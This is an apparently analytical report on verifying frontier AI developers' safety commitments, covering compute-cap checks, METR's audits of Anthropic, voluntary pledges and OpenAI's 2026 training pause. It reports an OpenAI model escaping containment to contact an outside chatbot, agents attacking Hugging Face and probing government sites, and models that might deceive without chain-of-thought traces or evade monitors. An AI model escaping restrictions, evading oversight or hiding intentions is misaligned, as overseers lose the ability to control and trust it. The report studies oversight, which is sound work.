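If a developer saves its weights at 1,000 points during a run, a verifier can rerun 10 of the stretches between them with about 1% of the original computation. But a developer could prepare a false record that passes, for example by submitting "training" code that reads finished weights out of the data file instead of learning them. Baker and colleagues collect tests that make this harder. A verifier can require the developer to start from random weights and take the data in a random order, so that it can't arrange either one to reach a chosen result. The verifier can also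 check that each saved copy of the model remembers the texts it has just seen better than those it saw earlier. Researchers have done only limited experiments with these tests, and a random data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data during training.

To protect the developer's code and weights, the reruns could happen in a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the machines, while the developer controls what leaves the building. Baker and colleagues cite a proposal by Harack and colleagues to physically isolate volunteers who work inside as human auditors. AI auditors could have their memory wiped instead. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this option was 1 to 4 years away, and cautioned that the models would need better defences against users who try to trick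 them into revealing secrets.

The layers based on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. Training a leading model has involved many people who might talk. The published contributor lists have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But a company could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and it needs fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Harack and colleagues think the technical work could take a few years, and until it is done, verification would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers and interviews.

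### Runs that nobody declares

A developer that promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations could prove that its new public model took 5 × 10²⁵ and still have trained a model ten times as large in another building.

How much a verifier must check depends on the promise, as Baker and colleagues point out.

| Promise | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|
| We serve the model we named | The declared answers came from that model |
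| We own no more than this many AI chips | There are no hidden chips |
| We trained nothing above this size | The declared training is accurate, the other declared work was not training, and there are no hidden chips |

A limit on chips is much easier to verify than a limit on training. The verifier only has to count chips and look for hidden ones, and doesn't need to see the developer's code. But a chip limit is less targeted, since it also reduces harmless uses such as answering customers.

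To verify a limit on training, the verifier has to account for the computing power in every known data centre. Sensors can help, but power use is an imprecise guide to how much work a chip has done. Chips run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their theoretical maximum performance, depending on the task and the software. Suppose the verifier assumes that the declared work ran at 50% of the maximum, but the developer secretly ran it at 60%. The work then takes only five-sixths of the time the verifier expects, which leaves 17% of the data centre's capacity free. In a centre with 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to about 17,000 chips, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A developer whose software is more efficient than the verifier assumes could therefore hide a large training run.

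Developers can also overstate how much harmless work they do. A company could report the same batch of customer answers twice, or add useless calculations to its declared code and then skip them, and use the time saved for training. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicates and inspecting the code for operations that don't affect the result. They consider the useless calculations the harder problem.

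To prevent hidden data centres, a verifier could track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, but it would also have to trace the chips already in use. Satellites can spot large buildings and their cooling systems, though a state could put a data centre underground. Developers are also learning to train one model across many smaller sites, which are harder to notice. Baker and colleagues add that a cheater could combine two small violations, one in a known data centre and one in a hidden one, so the verifier should set the detection threshold for each at half the size of violation that matters.

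A developer acting alone has limited ways to show that it has no hidden computing power. It can list its data centres and let auditors see its contracts with cloud companies, and its investors and suppliers would probably notice a secret purchase of 100,000 chips. This is decent evidence about a company that rents from a few large providers, but much weaker evidence about a government that builds its own chips and can order its companies to keep quiet.

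### What a verified compute cap is worth

Compute caps appeal to regulators because counting operations is easier than measuring dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for extra duties, and a US executive order that the government revoked in 2025 used 10²⁶. Both depended on developers to report their own figures.

The number of operations used to train a model has become a poor guide to what it can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of those were more capable than every earlier model. Even a strictly verified cap at 10²⁶ operations, the old American threshold, would not have prevented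 Anthropic from training them.

Kaplan also writes that outside estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have usually been too high. This supports the case for verification, because outsiders who guess from a model's abilities or price can be badly wrong. A developer could be well under a cap while the public believes it is close to the limit, and only a trusted check would settle the matter.

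A fixed compute cap restricts developers less as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by three quarters each year. After two years, a developer limited to 10²⁶ operations could train a model that would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁷ at the start. To hold abilities constant, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Lowering the cap makes it harder to verify. Under the same assumption, a model that takes 16,384 chips to train today would take 4,096 next year and 1,024 the year after. A margin of error or a warehouse that is too small to matter now could soon be large enough to hide a forbidden run. Over the 36 months that Peigné and colleagues need for a proof of concept, the computation required would fall 64-fold.

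Baker and colleagues accept that no cap can hold back a given ability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities become cheap. On this view, a cap that works for two years may be very valuable if people use that time to prepare. Sensors and taps are also most useful in that early period, when a violation still needs thousands of chips.

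Baker and colleagues suggest that governments needing more time could slow the trend itself by restricting the production of AI chips or the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan's essay gives some support to the second idea, since he still considers computing power possibly the most important resource for AI research. A limit on all the computing a company uses for research might therefore slow progress more than a limit on any single run, but it would also be harder to verify. One large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, while research consists of many small jobs that an auditor would have to distinguish from ordinary work for customers.

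## What checking by auditors and embedded evaluators costs

For now, only people can judge whether a developer's risk assessment is sound, whether its staff followed a safety procedure, or whether staff can object without harming their careers. Their time costs a leading developer very little compared with the overhead of protecting or proving its computations. Delays and leaked secrets could cost far more than the auditors' time. An auditor who needs the company's permission to be there may also hesitate to criticise it.

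### Questions that need a person

In 2025, Anthropic argued in a report that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It claimed that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide their reasoning during them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the argument at Anthropic's request. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but identified a weak step. Anthropic had reasoned that a deceptive model would leave traces in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. METR thought a model might learn to deceive by something like instinct, without writing any of it down. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm every test score in Anthropic's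 report but would not reveal this weakness, because the weakness is in how Anthropic interpreted the scores.

People can also follow up on a doubtful answer. METR asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model for writing about bad intentions in its chain of thought. Such training can teach a model to hide its intentions instead of abandoning them. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A technical check could have found this only if someone had known in advance which training records to search.

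METR learned less about whether staff felt free to object. It asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, and Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies applied and it had received no reports of breaches related to sabotage risks. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is weak evidence about a whole workforce, and employees with a grievance may be the least likely to volunteer.

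Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to the current enthusiasm for audits, arguing that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general even for people to confirm or disprove. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. She argues that outside investigators should instead concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could judge both the developer and the investigators. This would make outside checks more useful, but original research takes longer than checking a list of claims, and published evidence reveals more to competitors.

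### What METR saw, and how long it took

The 2025 review took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR's team received the full text of Anthropic's report, an internal critique of it, sample data from earlier tests, and written and spoken answers to its questions. Anthropic removed a few details from the public version, mostly about how it trains models and filters training data. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and thought the public lost little by not seeing them. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor problems, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of those in the draft. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

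METR was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. For example, METR (2026) thought that a survey about how people used the models had too small a sample and too coarse questions to reveal much about the overall risk.

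The next risk report, from August 2026, showed why it helps to have an outsider read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version acknowledged that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, though less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer has a reason to read borderline evidence in its own favour,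 and a reviewer who sees only the public summary may not realise that the evidence is borderline.

A check just before a release can be much less extensive. METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, running a few of its own tests but relying mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. A review can also cover several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

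The largest of these projects at a single company, published in November 2026, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| METR's work | What it saw | Recorded effort | Redactions and edits |
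|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Full report, internal critique, written answers, one interview to check them | Ten weeks from first draft to publication | Small, and METR thought them justified |
| Exercise with four developers, early 2026 | Best internal models, with raw chains of thought | One month | None that affected the conclusions, except where noted |
| Check of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, the model | 10 business days of access to the model | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
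| Study of research speed at Anthropic, 2026 | Data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and about 15 interviews | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Evaluators who work inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. An evaluator who works in the building can notice things that a visitor wouldn't think to ask about. For example, an embedded evaluator can watch what happens when a safety team asks to delay a release, instead of only reading the procedure for delays as a visitor would.

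Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started using embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the team with employee-like access. It also lists SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team has six people. It also reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

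The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. The evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

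These terms are narrower than those for the November study, in which Anthropic could redact anything not already public. The difference may be because METR began that study in August, before the announcement. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

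The reason is plausible, and leaving the material out even serves safety if faster rivals make the race more dangerous. But it also prevents readers from checking the central estimate. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question. An evaluator can usefully report that a company cancelled a check, but cannot insist on finishing it.

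In November, Amodei asked for legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators, risk assessments, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower overall development. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise. Until it does, or a law requires them, Anthropic can withdraw the access it has granted.

### The cost of the evaluators' time

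METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, so there is no fee to compare with the cost of other checks, but the study's staffing allows a rough estimate. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is a little over half a year of one person's work. At $500,000 a year per evaluator, a deliberately high assumption that includes office costs, the study would have cost about $260,000. If Anthropic's own staff had spent as many hours on it at twice the hourly cost, the total would still have been below $1 million.

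The table applies the same rate to larger teams and compares their cost with that of technical checks. The last column divides each amount by the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

| Check | Approximate cost | Share of one quarter's computing bill |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of a 1,000-question test | $40 | 0.0000004% |
| METR's eleven-week study | $260,000 | 0.003% |
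| Six embedded evaluators for a quarter | $750,000 | 0.008% |
| 100 embedded evaluators for a quarter | $12.5 million | 0.1% |
| Confidential computing for all work, at 3% overhead | $300 million | 3% |

Although using people to check a test score is expensive, they can check a company cheaply. A hundred evaluators would cost about 4% as much as protecting all of Anthropic's computation, and they could investigate questions that can't be answered with attestations. But they could not replace the hardware, because no team could watch billions of answers or notice that a server was running slightly different weights.

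The expense would be a greater burden for smaller developers, because an audit doesn't become much cheaper when a company has fewer customers. For a start-up that earns $5 million a year, $260,000 is about 5% of revenue. Evaluators' time is also harder to buy than chips, because few people can tell whether an argument about deceptive models is sound, and many of those who can already work for the developers.

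One visit is rarely enough, either. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. Someone has to check each important repair, and the total amount of checking depends on how often the company changes its systems.

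### The cost of waiting

Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than the evaluators' time. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, and the company holds it back for two weeks while outsiders test it. On revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the delay would cost about $130 million in sales, or 500 times the estimated cost of METR's study. The 2025 review took ten weeks, which is equivalent to an overhead of about 64% under the formula that converts overheads into lost time.

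Most of METR's longer reviews did not delay a release. The 2025 review covered models customers were already using, and the November study examined a trend across many models. But a review that finishes after the release cannot prevent harm the model causes before the review is finished. It can still improve the next risk report, or lead the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

A developer could reduce the delay by letting evaluators in earlier. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and have most of their questions answered before it is ready, so the final check would only need to cover what had changed. This is a good practical argument for Amodei's proposal, but it works only if the company shows evaluators unfinished models and they have enough people to keep up. Without early access, developers that release a new model every few weeks may treat ten days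 as the longest check they can accept.

### The cost of showing secrets to outsiders

Every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

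A nonprofit with a few dozen staff will struggle to keep documents as secure as a company that spends billions. If evaluators use the developer's laptops and offices, the documents can stay on the developer's systems, which reduces the risk of a breach. But this also makes it easier for the developer to watch the evaluators, and its staff may be less willing to confide in someone using a company laptop.

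The confidential-computing demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed another way to limit what evaluators learn. The parties agree beforehand on what a program will calculate and release, so the auditor can learn the result without seeing the underlying records.

This approach might have suited the check that Anthropic dropped. A program could read the records of every computing job, add up the hours spent on safety and on capabilities, and release only the two totals. People would still have to confirm that the records were complete and decide what counts as safety work, which takes judgement when the same experiment can serve both purposes. The approach would have helped much less with the redactions in METR's November study, because Anthropic was worried about what rivals could learn from the findings themselves, and protected hardware cannot keep published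 findings secret.

Most of the expense of such a check would also be for people's time. A safety test on protected chips costs tens of dollars to run, but specialists from each organisation have to write the program, read it line by line and agree that its output reveals no secrets. That work is worthwhile for a test that many developers will repeat, but it would usually take too long for a question that an auditor thinks of during an interview.

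### Depending on the company under review

METR says it takes no funding from leading AI companies, which avoids the conflict of interest that comes with fees. But it acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, so accepting them is not so different from accepting money. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

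Personal ties are another concern. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation. During the November study, a member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Curi also reports the defence that AI research is a small field, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Both points are probably true, but an accountant with similar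 ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator can easily avoid holding shares, but always depends on the company operationally, for a desk, a laptop and permission to stay. METR has warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

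So far, METR has not obviously lost access to Anthropic by criticizing it. METR published its negative review of the February risk report in May 2026, and five months later it had more access than before. This counts against Gyges's view that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all. But this is one evaluator's experience with one company that had publicly promised outside scrutiny, and the findings had not yet delayed or prevented an important release. A developer that dislikes tough reviews could also choose a more lenient evaluator from the start, leaving no disagreement for outsiders to notice.

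Gyges's objection about numbers is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. To embed six people at each of six companies, METR would need 36, which is roughly its entire staff.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google promised to work with outside auditors by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord also calls for strong internal controls, but it contains no details and no penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

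The accord set no dates for its four commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force in early December.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
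| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is complying |

Outsiders can easily check most of these steps, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year, but this gives them much less information about safety. As Stan points out, the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor who started on 31 December and took as long as METR did for its November study would finish in mid-March. The board committees could therefore meet in January, as planned, with no audit results to discuss. A company could also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor for a narrow task and giving it little access.

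The deadlines leave four weeks for up to six companies to choose auditors from a small field. Consulting firms have far more staff than the nonprofits, but not necessarily the right skills. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and not, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A law on audit standards that California passed in September may eventually help customers tell a demanding audit from a superficial one.

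Karpf rejects the White House's preference for letting the industry police itself and thinks outside supervision needs the government's power to punish behind it. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, similarly complained to Curi that voluntary transparency rests on the companies' goodwill. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Under his proposal, a developer could still pay for the audit but would no longer be the only one to see an unwelcome result.

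## Which commitments developers have kept, dropped or made checkable

If safety commitments are more credible when verification costs less, developers should have a better record on promises that outsiders can easily check. Their record since 2023 only partly fits this prediction. They have mostly published what was easy to confirm and good for business, and they have dropped or failed to document several harder promises. But they still have not provided some evidence that would cost them almost nothing, so cost cannot fully explain their record.

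### The 2023 White House promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws and publish what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The White House did not set up a system to monitor the promises.

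*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight promises. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, because the companies had promised things like "advancing privacy" without saying what would count.

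The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero for that. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected.

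The results for single indicators are more informative than the totals.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
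| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models can do, which also serves as advertising. All of them also belonged to the same government-run consortium, and membership was enough to meet the criterion in the second row. Far fewer gave evidence about their internal conduct, such as whether a safety team had the resources or authority to act.

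Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.) Companies have a reasonable excuse for secrecy, because detailed descriptions of their defences could help attackers. But Wang and colleagues argue that at least one company had disclosed evidence for each indicator, so the others could probably have said more.

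The average score on the promise about bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy does not explain these scores, because a bounty works only if people know about it. A company could provide evidence by announcing its bounty on a web page, but nobody required this, and companies faced no obvious consequences for staying silent.

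The promises were also loose in scope. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could sign it without changing how it treated its current products. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, suited to each company's business, with a public progress report after perhaps six months. Such reports could also help show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, which the scores cannot show because a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway.

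### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI also promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, over four years. This promise was hard for outsiders to check, even though its number and deadline make it look easier to check than anything on the White House list. Outsiders knew neither how much computing power OpenAI had nor how much its new alignment team received. OpenAI also didn't make clear whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received, or how much the team should get each year.

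Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. The public therefore learned about the apparent failure from unhappy staff, and might not have learned about it if those staff had stayed.

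OpenAI could still argue that it has time to keep the literal promise, because the four years end in mid-2027. The promised amount has also become easier to provide. If the company's computing power has grown tenfold since 2023, a fifth of what it had then is 2% of what it has now.

Checking the promise would have cost only about $210,000, enough for two auditors at $500,000 a year each to spend eleven weeks on the records of computing jobs. Access would have been the main obstacle, as it was when Anthropic dropped METR's similar check in 2026.

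### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Version 3.0 removed that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

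Outsiders could read the policy for free and see when it changed, but they could not easily tell whether Anthropic had reached the point where it had to pause, because that depended on the company's own tests and how it interpreted them.

According to Anthropic (2026), the tests were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models appeared before such studies were finished.

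Another reason the company gave was that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. It also said that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place on its own. The RAND Corporation, for example, judged in a report that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

In the press, the company put more weight on competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

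The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless, and asked why any other company should make a promise Anthropic could not keep. In Anthropic's defence, it had always planned to revise the policy, and it announced the change openly. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic's gave outsiders little protection if the company could delete it before then.

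Deleting the commitment apparently did the company little harm. Critics complained, but its revenue kept growing. The company may have lost some customers or recruits over the change, but too few to show in its accounts.

Cheaper verification would have dealt with only one of Anthropic's reasons. A quick, conclusive test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon would have made the threshold much clearer. But the unclear threshold was a problem of measuring risk, and a proof that Anthropic had reported its test scores honestly would not have solved it or stopped Anthropic's competitors.

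Anthropic kept parts of the old policy that it could afford. In May 2025 it switched on stronger safeguards for some models, at what it describes as a reasonable cost. These included filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders could partly check the safeguards by trying to get past the filters.

The new policy relies on "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. The company also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to have outsiders review the reports in some circumstances. Anyone can check whether a report has appeared, and Anthropic published reports in February and August 2026. That check reveals little about a report's quality, though, and METR found that the February report did not adequately support one of its main claims. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end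 of May, so anyone checking whether the company kept its commitments has to track which version applied.

After Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it delayed training by six weeks. A developer can therefore behave better than it promised, but outsiders cannot plan around restraint that the developer has not committed to.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in its restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped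 running them with tools.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). According to TechSpot, OpenAI also planned to confirm that its fixes worked, do more adversarial testing, and start a new training run instead of continuing with the model that had escaped. Outsiders could not tell when OpenAI had met these conditions, because OpenAI judged that itself.

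They could confirm very little about the pause either. News reports of the pause and the restart relied on OpenAI's own statements. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

Even the pause's starting date is uncertain. Condon says OpenAI decided to halt hours after it disclosed other incidents on Friday 25 September. The company later dated the pause from 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company may have announced the pause late, but the five-day difference is almost half of an 11-day pause, and outsiders have no independent record to settle the question.

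METR and Redwood Research reported on OpenAI's internal monitoring the day before the company announced the restart. Their findings help outsiders judge the safeguards, but a weakness in monitoring isn't evidence that training had or hadn't stopped.

An audit of OpenAI's pause would have cost about $40,000, assuming two people paid $500,000 a year each spent two weeks on the records of computing jobs. By comparison, an 11-day delay is equivalent to an overhead of about 8% if AI costs fall 13-fold a year. OpenAI accepted the delay but didn't pay for the much cheaper audit, which would have made the pause easier to believe.

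Future pauses could be easier to check. 日本時事新聞 describes a central system called Control Room, which can stop the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop. If the system keeps a log, an auditor could see when jobs stopped and restarted. The auditor would also need evidence that no jobs ran outside Control Room.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases, which are detailed arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star". If companies published such documents, outsiders could examine the reasons for restarting, but they would still need other evidence that work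 had stopped.

That same month, OpenAI also withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Anyone could confirm for free that the model had not been released, but not that safety was the reason. The training pause may also have happened, but the public had no similar way to confirm it.

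A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The public had to take both OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's claim on trust, though Anthropic at least offered a 186-page risk report in support, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

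### Private products with attestation

Large technology companies have already built attestation into AI services, mainly to protect customers' privacy. Developers are also studying it as a way to protect their weights.

| System | What the check covers | Who relies on the check | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The software on Apple's servers | The user's device and independent researchers | Keeping requests private |
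| Google's Private AI Compute | The servers that handle requests and run the model | Google's own systems, on behalf of users | Keeping requests private |
| Anthropic's research with Pattern Labs | Each stage of a server's start-up | The server that holds the decryption keys | Protecting weights and customers' data |

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone to process. Before sending a request, the phone checks that a server's signed software measurement appears in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect and pays them for finding serious flaws.

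Apple's phones send data only to servers that can identify their software. This protects even customers who would ignore missing evidence or do not know what an attestation is. Apple can do this because it controls the phone, the server and the software on both. The company promises that nobody will keep or read the request, but the attestation does not show whether the model passed a safety test.

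The system Google described in November 2025 handles incoming requests on protected processors and runs the model on a protected version of Google's own AI chips. According to noze, a server receives the credentials it needs only after its attestation matches Google's "internal reference values". This is a useful defence against a tampered server, but because the values are internal, an outsider who relies on the check has to trust Google to choose the right ones.

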